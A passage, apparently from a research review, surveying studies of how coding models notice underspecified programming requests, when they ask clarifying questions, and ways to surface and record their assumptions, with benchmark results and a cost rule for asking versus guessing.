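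Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model played the user and knew what the program should do. As in ClarifyGPT, the first model asked a question whenever its samples disagreed, and the conversation ended once the samples agreed.

| Descriptions | Solved without questions | Solved after the conversation | Wrong, no question asked | Wrong despite questions |
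|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 16.4% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 36.5% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 41.7% |

(The last column is the remainder after the two before it.)

The paper reports that a single question raised detrimental collapse on the MBPP sets from 23.0–49.7% to 37.3–76.5%, although more tasks were solved after the conversation in every set. Collapse rises largely because the conversations stop only when the samples agree, so every task that is still wrong at that point counts as a detrimental collapse. On the ambiguous tasks, for instance, 51.3% were solved and the other 48.7% had collapsed.

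The fourth column is the clearest measure of what the method misses. On the incomplete tasks, about twice as many failures occurred without a question as with one. Some failures have causes other than a missed choice. Even with the original descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini solved only 75.8% of MBPP tasks and 28.1% of LiveCodeBench tasks at the first attempt.

Jia and colleagues found that clarifying questions can be poor. They adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions using the examples in the request. For the vowel task, four of its five questions were unrelated to any alternative interpretation, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. After it added these questions and answers to the request, the share of correct programs fell from 10% to zero.

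### Comparing different models

A second model may not share the first one's habits. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same application, gives an example from a project to translate existing code. A wrong translation had already been accepted, and it was found only because a second model, which was being tested as a way to save money, behaved differently on that piece of code. The paper treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, since models share training data and defaults.

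Yang and colleagues, who built the Orchid benchmark, recommend treating a large conflict between programs as a warning sign and clarifying the requirement before going on. But a bug in one program can also cause a conflict, so someone has to check the cause of each one.

### Listing what the request leaves open

A model can also read the request and list its open choices without writing any programs. This avoids collapse, because a model can name an alternative that it would never choose itself. Mitsui tested this on ten tasks, each with a known open choice, and had a model review each task three times. When the model looked for problems in the finished code and tests, it named the open choice in 4 of the 30 reviews. When it looked for gaps in the request instead, it named the choice in all 30.

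The drawback is that the lists are long. A typical review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the known choice. Some of the others may also have been real open choices, but a user would still have to read them.

Ordinary tests don't reliably reveal that a choice was open. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for tasks with two interpretations, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could distinguish the two interpretations.

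Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, compared several methods on 419 underspecified tasks and 80 fully specified ones. CONTRA lists possible questions over several rounds, then removes any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. It also checks that different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. Each method could ask up to five questions per task:

| Method | Questions that matched a known open choice | Known open choices found |
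|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

(These are averages for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions were off target, probably in part because programs also disagree when one has a bug. It found 37.4% of the open choices with GPT-5-mini but only 17.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

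CONTRA did better on both measures, but it still missed more than 60% of the open choices. Before filtering, its list of questions covered 50.2% of the open choices, but only 21.6% of the questions were on target. One of the most useful filters removed questions that the request already answers. Without it, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that were on target fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

GPT-4o judged whether each question matched one on the benchmark's list, so a sensible question that wasn't on the list counted as a miss. Better questions also made little difference to the final code. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the underspecified tasks with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when it decided for itself whether to ask.

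### Classifying the description

A classifier predicts from the text of a request alone whether something is wrong with it. General-purpose models are not very good at this. *When Prompts Go Wrong* found that even GPT-4, the best model it tested, had only modest success at identifying unclear descriptions, and that ambiguous ones were the hardest to recognise.

Akli and colleagues trained a small model to sort descriptions into four types: clean, vaguely worded, missing a requirement or badly formatted. They trained it on 8,766 descriptions, half of them originals and half with defects that GPT-5-mini had introduced. The model's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.56 when given four worked examples.

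The classifier's most common mistake was confusing clean descriptions with ones missing a requirement. Vague words and typing errors are visible in the text, but a well-written sentence with a condition removed can look complete.

The classifier flagged 83 of 456 original descriptions that were supposed to be clean. Three researchers checked the 33 that came from MBPP and confirmed that 24 were underspecified, so about a quarter of those were false alarms. This result is encouraging because the classifier was trained on artificial defects. It also means that some of the "clean" descriptions in its training data were probably defective. A classifier takes little compute to run on every request, but it can only warn a user that something is missing, so another method is needed to identify the missing information.

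### Comparing logical translations

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, sampled logical formulas instead of programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the five formulas were equivalent. The solver considers every possible value, so it can find a disagreement that a set of test inputs might miss.

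One requirement limits air in the blood line to 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next limits it to 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, where both ranges could apply. A tester who tried only 100 and 300 mL/min would have missed the disagreement.

The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Hall and Eiers didn't check how many of the 12 an engineer would call ambiguous, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. At least one may be a false alarm, because its translations stopped disagreeing after a rewrite that mainly changed "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode", which means much the same thing. The other 52 requirements aren't necessarily clear, since by the sampling bound, five identical translations leave up to a 45% chance that the next one differs.

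When translations disagreed, the model rewrote the requirement until all five matched. One requirement was for a pump to deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The model changed this to "exactly the set rate". The translations then agreed, but the model had removed the volume option, and the user would have to notice this when reviewing the new wording.

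## Deciding whether to ask

A model that has noticed an open choice can guess, or it can ask the user a clarifying question. A question takes the user's time even when the guess would have been right, while a wrong guess means redoing some of the work. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *C* the cost of redoing the work if it isn't, and *Q* the cost of the question. Asking is cheaper when

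(1 − *p*) × *C* > *Q*.

Suppose a manager wants a sales report and doesn't specify whether to include refunded orders. The model has a 75% chance of guessing correctly, a wrong guess leads to 40 minutes of rework, and a question takes 5 minutes of the manager's time. Guessing leads to 0.25 × 40 = 10 minutes of rework on average, so the model should ask. Guessing and asking would take the same average time if the model had an 87.5% chance of guessing correctly, because 0.125 × 40 = 5.

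The model can also guess and tell the manager what it assumed. Suppose the assumption takes a minute to read and lets the manager catch a wrong guess early, which cuts the rework to 10 minutes. This approach takes 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 minutes on average, less than asking or guessing silently.

| Chance of guessing right | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 min | 6 min | 5 min |
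| 75% | 10 min | 3.5 min | 5 min |
| 90% | 4 min | 2 min | 5 min |
| 98% | 0.8 min | 1.2 min | 5 min |

With these numbers, the model should ask when *p* is below 60% and guess silently only when *p* is above about 97%. In between, it should state its assumption and carry on.

All of this assumes that the manager reads the statement. If the manager overlooks it, a wrong guess still costs 40 minutes. When *p* is 75%, stating the assumption beats asking only if the manager notices it more than 80% of the time, which is a lot to expect of a line at the end of a long report. (When every interpretation is cheap to compute, as with many database queries, the model can give all the answers instead of asking.)

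### Where the rule fails

Some mistakes can't be undone, so their harm can't be measured by the work needed to fix them. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the current account, emptying it and triggering overdraft fees the user can't afford.

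Deciding whether to ask is also difficult when a mistake would be very serious. If a mistake would take 40 hours to repair, a 5-minute question is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below about 0.2%, and there is little reason to think that a model can estimate its own reliability that precisely. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, it is safer to confirm the specific effect every time, however confident the model is.

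The rule also depends on someone being there to answer. If an agent stops at midnight to ask a question, the delay grows from 5 minutes to 8 hours. The agent can usually do better by finishing whatever doesn't depend on the answer, picking the option that is easiest to change, and leaving the question for the morning.

Even when the user is present, the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and a model's consistency is a poor guide to *p*. The rule also counts only the user's time, although a wrong guess about tied job applicants may deprive one of them of the job.

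### How often agents ask

Coding agents rarely ask questions unless their instructions push them to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 reports of bugs and other issues from real Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, often cutting code snippets and error messages, then played a user who could answer the agent's questions using the full version. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any.

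The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened report, varied how strongly they encouraged questions, and recorded whether the agents asked any in the first three turns. An ideal agent would ask about all the shortened reports and none of the full ones.

| Model | Encouragement | Asked about a full report | Didn't ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mild | 8% | 44% |
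| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% |

Strong encouragement, which meant telling the agent that questions were critical to success, helped Claude Sonnet 4, but Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing. The shortened reports had less detail than most vague reports people write, so their gaps should have been easy to notice. These models are old now, though, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already much better at this than the others.

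When the instructions made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Llama reached 54%.

One way to get more questions is to have a separate agent decide whether to ask. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested a setup in which one agent looked for missing information while another wrote the code. On a similar set of shortened reports, the two-agent setup solved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

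The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. Fang and colleagues tried the same approach with four models on short programming problems. On average, the share of known open choices they asked about rose only from 19.3% to 23.6%. GPT-5.5 solved slightly more problems than when it decided alone (63.7% against 62.5%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer (55.5% against 56.1%).

### The gaps that models miss

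Those programming problems came from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students made 419 underspecified tasks by deleting one to three details from complete programming problems. For each deleted detail, they wrote a key question that would recover it. At every turn, a model must either ask one question or write the program.

The average task had 1.65 gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were unrelated to the deleted details. When a task had two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

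Models were best at noticing a missing unit or a missing number of decimal places. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning asked about every gap in numerical precision. They did much worse on three other types:

- **Ordering**, such as whether updates happen one at a time or all at once. Three of the five models never asked about it.
- **Comparison rules**, such as how to break a tie. The best model asked about 12.5% of these gaps.
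- **Collection rules**, such as what makes an item count as active. No model asked about more than 16.7%.

Fractions like one in eight and one in six suggest that some of these categories contain only a few cases, so the exact rates mean little. But the weakness on ties matches what Xu and colleagues found with database queries. A missing tie rule is harder to notice than a missing unit because a number without a unit looks incomplete, while the need for a tie rule becomes clear only when someone imagines two equal scores.

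With its reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions (0.24 per task) and solved fewer of the tasks (34.3% instead of 38.2%), though it did slightly better on complete descriptions. This result comes from only one model, but it would make sense if the extra reasoning goes into working out the details of an interpretation the model has already adopted.

### Scoring a conversation

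ClarifyCodeBench scores questions by how early the useful ones come. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if the question at turn *i* matches a key question that the model hasn't asked yet, and 0 otherwise. If the model asks *n* questions and the task has *K* key questions, the score is

[*h*₁/log₂ 2 + *h*₂/log₂ 3 + … + *hₙ*/log₂(*n* + 1)] ÷ [1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3 + … + 1/log₂(*m* + 1)],

where *m* is the smaller of *n* and *K*. The bottom line is the best total that *n* questions could have earned.

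Suppose a task has two key questions, and the model asks neither at turn 1, one at turn 2 and the other at turn 3. The numerator is 0 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13. Asking them at turns 1 and 2 would have given 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.13/1.63, or about 0.69.

Under this formula, a model that asks one key question at turn 1 and then stops gets a perfect 1.0, because *n* = 1 makes the denominator 1, even though the model missed the other question. The benchmark has a second score for asking the right number of questions, and it's best to read the two together.

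In the original tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest for early key questions, at 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 0.21. Newer models aren't clearly better. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 0.16, Grok 4.5 scored 0.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.34 when the models decided for themselves whether to ask. Most of GPT-5.5's questions (59%) matched a key question, but it asked so few that it covered only 15% of the gaps. The comparison with the older models is rough because the newer ones ran with low reasoning effort and a slightly lower limit on questions.

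In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how long agents take to get the answers. They made 2,250 tasks by rewriting each of 750 programming tasks in three ways: removing the goal, removing a technical condition, and replacing a precise term with a vague one. The instructions given to the eleven agents encouraged them to ask questions, and a scripted user answered.

GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, taking an average of 1.49 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and took 2.40 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and then ask about the sort order. The average counts only the conditions an agent recovered, so an agent can have a low average while missing most of the conditions. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered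 only 39.6%.

Tasks with vague terms such as "clean up" and "organize" were the hardest. When GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions, it solved 6.7% of them, compared with 9.8% of tasks with no goal and 10.4% of tasks missing a condition. It solved 89% of the tasks once everything was clear. The gap is partly due to how severe the rewrites were, since few people leave out the purpose of a request altogether.

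### What the answers are worth

The best evidence on current models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 tasks built from software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. An agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, who knows the full requirements but answers only what the agent asks. The agent then writes the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every test.

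GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%. The lowest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39%. To measure the value of the conversation, the researchers tested two models with and without it:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
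| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Part of the improvement comes from learning details the tests depend on, such as how to start the program and how to format its output, though a real client might accept a different format. Still, the gain is large, and the last column shows that the agents could have gained much more by asking better questions.

The agents had instructions to ask about anything unclear, and they could ask any number of questions without penalty. Under the decision rule, such an agent should keep asking as long as it expects a useful answer. But when the agents chose to stop, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. So even a model that is willing to ask may be bad at judging when it knows enough.

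### Questions that users can answer

A question is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. Suppose the user can answer with probability *a*, and otherwise the model has to guess anyway. Asking then beats a silent guess when

*a* × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *Q*.

In the sales report example, guessing without asking wastes 10 minutes on average, so a 5-minute question is worth asking only if the manager can answer it more than half the time.

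Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, compared questions that users could and couldn't answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as the error message or Python version. Questions about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run, were usually unanswerable.

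By this measure, only 36.9% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. At that rate, guessing would be better than asking in the sales example. The true share is probably higher, because a person who reports a bug usually knows things they didn't write down and can run a command to find out more.

They also estimated which information mattered most by removing different parts of the reports and seeing how often an agent still fixed the bug. Details of the error had the strongest link to success, followed by guidance on how to write the fix. A description of the expected behaviour mattered less, which fits poorly with the finding by Kim and colleagues that stating the desired behaviour made bug fixes more successful. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

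The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. Its reward was the average of four scores:

1. the share of questions that the report hadn't already answered
2. the share that were specific to this report and didn't repeat one another
3. the share that the user could answer
4. the average importance of the information requested

A set of questions that failed an early check got no reward. Otherwise, the model could have raised its score for answerable questions by asking about things the user had already explained.

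| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by three bugs out of 250, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Without the score for answerable questions, CLARITI's success rate dropped to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too small a change to explain the drop in success.

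An agent can also ask the user fewer questions by looking for the answers first. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code, then asked about four questions per issue, mostly on behaviour. Qwen 3 Coder asked six right away, and it could have answered some of them from the code.

### Checking that the answer matters

If every answer to a question leads to the same program, a wrong guess costs nothing and there's no reason to ask. CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues built for choosing questions, tests this before it interrupts anyone:

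1. A model writes two plausible answers to the question.
2. It writes three programs for each answer.
3. The system runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs.
4. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it.
5. The system keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

For the question "Should the list put the highest score first?", the "yes" programs turn 3, 9, 5 into 9, 5, 3, and the "no" programs turn it into 3, 5, 9. The outputs differ, so the question passes. If one of the three "yes" programs has a bug and returns nothing, the other two outvote it, a protection that ClarifyGPT lacks.

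The test made GPT-5-mini's questions more accurate but also removed some good ones. The share of questions that matched a known open choice rose from 28.0% to 36.2%, while the share of open choices the model found fell from 38.9% to 34.6%. A good question can fail the test if the inputs don't expose the difference between answers, or if the programs for one answer are too unreliable to agree with each other.

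Using six programs per question also takes a lot of computing. The number of checks fell by 66% to 96% in a version that tests a question only when the system is about to ask it. Question quality hardly changed for three of the four models but fell sharply for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The user may not care about a difference in behaviour. Someone who wants a rough total, for example, may not mind whether the program rounds halves up or down, even though the choice changes the output. The test can rule out questions whose answers wouldn't change the program's behaviour, but it doesn't measure *C*, the harm a wrong guess would do to this user.

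### Why models seldom ask

Models mostly learn from examples and tests that call for a complete answer in one turn. Suppose a programming test gives one point for a correct program and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of guessing what the author meant earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by asking. If training uses the same scoring, it will teach the model to guess.

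The preferred answers in the training data that Shaikh and colleagues studied also contained fewer questions than the rejected ones. Someone comparing two replies to a single message is likely to prefer the one that already does the task, even if a few more messages would show that it was the wrong task.

Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason models don't ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder never asked when it had the choice, even when strongly encouraged. Yet it obtained more information than any other model they tested when they required it to ask. Sikes and Sreedharan also report that none of the four open models they tested on planning puzzles asked anything unprompted. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt told the models to name the user's goals, so a direct answer was the natural response.

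Training can change how often a model asks questions. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?*, Wu, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model on problems that needed clarification. On a benchmark of such problems, it then asked questions in 63.6% of cases, and 51.9% of its questions were good, more than double the rate of the comparison models. Its ability to write code remained competitive. Because every problem in the benchmark needed a question, these results don't show that the model would avoid asking when nothing is missing, so training also has to include clear requests.

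*Curiosity by Design* (2025) separates deciding whether to ask from writing the questions. A classifier first decides whether a request is clear enough to program, and a second model writes questions only if it isn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead changes the training reward so that the model gets credit for a question only if it reduces the model's uncertainty about what the user wants.

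### Committing too early

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that models that answer without asking often don't correct themselves when the user supplies the missing details later. Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, on tasks that included code, database queries, arithmetic and summaries.

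One of the problems is about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight. He makes 20 an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the model receives the melting rate last, it may already have answered 60/20 = 3 hours. Since 8 snowballs melt each hour, Jay gains only 12, so the model has to discard its first calculation to reach the right answer, 60/12 = 5 hours.

Models performed 39% worse on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces together in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the split wording doesn't explain the drop. With the pieces spread over several messages, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points.

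Laban and Hayashi identify four causes. Models offer a full solution too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on that solution even when it is wrong, and their answers become longer and more convoluted. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long replies make all this worse, because they add assumptions that the model later treats as things the user said. The two reasoning models in the study wrote longer replies than the others and did no better.

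GPT-4o scored 93.0 on four of the tasks with the full instruction and 59.1 when the instruction arrived in pieces. A final message that restated everything raised the score only to 76.6, probably because the earlier wrong attempts were still in the conversation. A user who has settled the details over several messages may therefore do better to copy all of them into a new conversation.

The models date from 2025 or before, and few people reveal a request one fact at a time. But a test in *SWE-Clar* suggests that the problem persists. Li and colleagues let two 2026 models keep questioning the client while writing the software, instead of asking everything first. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both also gave worse answers to questions about the requirements afterwards. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with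 new information, though they didn't test this directly.

*C* in the decision rule changes as the work proceeds. Correcting a wrong guess may take one sentence if the model hasn't built anything on it yet. An hour later, the same correction can leave traces of the old assumption throughout the work, so a question is usually most useful at the start.

### What developers tell models to do

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models follow similar reasoning. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. If a mistake would do little harm, the assistant should make a reasonable attempt and state any important assumptions. This is the 3.5-minute option in the sales example.

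Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. According to the constitution, the moment before a destructive action is when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay.

Both documents leave the model to estimate how likely and how serious a mistake would be, but the benchmarks suggest that models are poor at even noticing that there is a choice to make. The software around a model also affects how often it asks. Fang and colleagues ran the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two coding products, Claude Code and OpenHands. Given 80 complete task descriptions, it asked an unnecessary question on 5% of them in Claude Code and 32.5% in OpenHands. When the descriptions were incomplete,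 it asked about only 6.3% of the known gaps in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenHands, so the extra questions in OpenHands came with almost no improvement in finding real gaps.

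## Showing the choices and recording the answers

A model that doesn't stop to ask can still show the user what it chose, or what it is about to choose. There are several ways to do this. Take the request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius, which leaves open what a negative radius means:

| Method | What the user sees | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of assumptions | "The function accepts negative radii", next to the code | After the model writes the code | The list may not match the code |
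| Plan to approve | "Step 1: compute the volume from the radius" | Before the model writes the code | The plan can leave out the same detail as the request |
| Pair of results | For a radius of −2, either an error or −33.51 | Before or after | Someone has to find an input that separates the readings |
| Test that records the decision | A check that a radius of −2 causes an error | Whenever the code changes | It checks only one case |

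### A list of assumptions beside the code

Wu, who sorted the implicit assumptions in model-written code into six categories, also built a tool to display them. AssumptionMiner works in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** A model receives the request and the finished code. It lists every decision in the code that the request doesn't require, gives at least one realistic alternative for each, and rates its severity as low, medium or high.
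2. **Linking.** The tool searches the code for keywords from each assumption, then narrows the match to the smallest relevant block of lines.
3. **Regeneration.** If the user edits an assumption or picks an alternative, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

The tool shows each assumption as a card, colored red, amber or green by severity. Pointing at a card highlights the related lines of code. In the login example, a user could change MD5 to bcrypt on one card, and the tool would rewrite the hashing function without changing the session code.

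Wu compared the tool's lists for 180 programs with a reference list of 676 assumptions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the tool's assumptions that match the reference list. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference list that the tool finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Combining two open models gave the best result that didn't involve GPT-4o, which had written the reference list. Precision was 0.810 and recall was 0.823, for an F1 score of 0.816.

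That score gives credit for finding the right category of assumption. Suppose the reference list for the two-numbers function has one assumption about error policy, that an empty list means no pair exists. A tool that instead lists "only one pair exists" gets full credit, because that is also about error policy. When a match required the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66.

The tool listed 689 assumptions, so the two scores represent about 557 and 452 matches. In roughly 105 cases, it apparently found the right category but named a different decision. Some of these may have been real matches, since descriptions were compared using a similarity score that gave the same result as a person on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. But the stricter score is still the better guide for users, because a card about one decision doesn't help them find another.

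The reference list may also be incomplete. Two developers checked the assumptions GPT-4o had listed for 30 of the programs and rejected only two, but they didn't look for ones it had missed. The open models are fairly old and small, so newer ones may do better.

The later stages are less reliable. For the assumptions that people had checked, 56.9% of the links pointed to roughly the right lines, slightly worse than the 60.6% from a plain keyword search. Having a model find the lines raised the share of correct links to 64.2%.

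When one assumption changed, the tool altered about 24% of the program's text, compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program and 55% when it rewrote the program from scratch. But one in six of the tool's revised programs wasn't valid Python, while the other methods always produced valid code. Most failures happened because a change in one place broke something elsewhere. After a switch from MD5 to bcrypt, for example, the code that handled wrong passwords might still depend on the old hashing. For now, it seems safer to let the model edit the whole program and then check what changed.

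### Approving a plan

A plan lets the user object before the model has built anything, when corrections take the least effort. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that some developers put a lot of work into this stage. Some have the agent interview them for missing details. One had two models write plans for the same job, then merge and check them, since a disagreement between plans can expose a gap. Another wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch.

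But a plan can leave out the same details as the request. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may add T to the route but leave out how long the stop lasts, which the program also needs. A user who reads the plan will see the stop and may not think of its length.

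An agent may also depart from its plan. Several of the developers checked the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. But one of them described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. The interviews show that this happens but not how often, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company and the interviews date from mid-2025.

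Experimental evidence suggests that people often trust bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Three of the plans were flawed. The clearest case was a request for two currency exchanges. The plan put both in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

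Other participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out, and 104 of these 121 people changed at least one. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the three plans that had started out correct all got worse on average, and editing lowered the success rate on one of those tasks, setting alarms, from 89–95% to 75–82%. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort.

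The participants were paid, took part online, and used an old model for tasks that were not their own. The flaw in the currency plan also concerned a format that a tutorial had explained but that is easy to forget. Developers may do better with plans for their own projects. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a user's approval of a plan as proof that they noticed the choices in it.

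### Choosing between results

A user can also judge what a program does with a particular input. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks users to accept or reject tests. One of its examples is a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". It's unclear whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", which has three sequences.

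TiCoder has a model write many programs and tests, then runs every test on every program. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test scores

min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. A test that splits ten programs five to five scores 1, and either answer from the user removes half of them. A nine-to-one split scores 0.11, and a test that all ten pass scores 0. If the user decides that the programs should return false for "aa_bb_cc", TiCoder discards every program that returns true.

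Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the system, each on a different task. In the plain version, they looked for a correct program among five candidates. In the other two, they first answered questions about two tests, and their answers removed some of the wrong programs.

| Version | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
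| Accept or reject each test | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the expected output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Accepting or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy. Supplying outputs improved it less, and that gain could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load.

One task shows why supplying the output is harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 filled in accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test. They also warn that people might have accepted 3 if the test had included it.

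The researchers answered questions about the tasks so that participants knew what the program should do. The study is therefore evidence that tests help people recognise the program they want, but it doesn't show whether tests help people who haven't yet formed a preference.

TiCoder's larger experiment used a simulated user who always answered correctly. One answer raised the success rate of a version of GPT-4 on the MBPP benchmark from 67.1% to 81.6%. Putting all of the benchmark's tests into the prompt gave about the same rate, 80.9%. TiCoder also used more computing, because it had 100 programs to choose from.

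The method works only if the sampled programs disagree. If semantic collapse has left every program accepting "aa_bb_cc", no test about the number of sequences can distinguish between them, and TiCoder has no basis for selecting such a test to show the user.

### Keeping the answer as a test

Mitsui gets around this problem by naming the open choice first and creating the disagreement on purpose. The result is a decision pin, which records the open choice, an input and the result that a person chose for that input. For the sphere, the process works as follows:

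1. A model lists what the request leaves open, including what to do with a negative radius.
2. The model writes two throwaway programs that differ on that point. One reports an error for a negative radius, and the other puts the number into the formula unchanged.
3. The model proposes an input, and the system runs both programs on it. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both, so the system would reject it. A radius of −2 gives an error in one and −33.51 in the other, so the system keeps it.
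4. The person sees both results and picks one.
5. The system saves the choice. It gives the pin to the model as an instruction for the real program, then runs it as a test on what the model writes.

If the person prefers an error, the test could look like this:

```python
import pytest

def test_negative_radius():
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        volume_sphere(-2)
```

Ordinary tests often don't cover the choice. In Mitsui's experiment, 42.7% of test sets couldn't distinguish between the two readings, ranging from 31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model.

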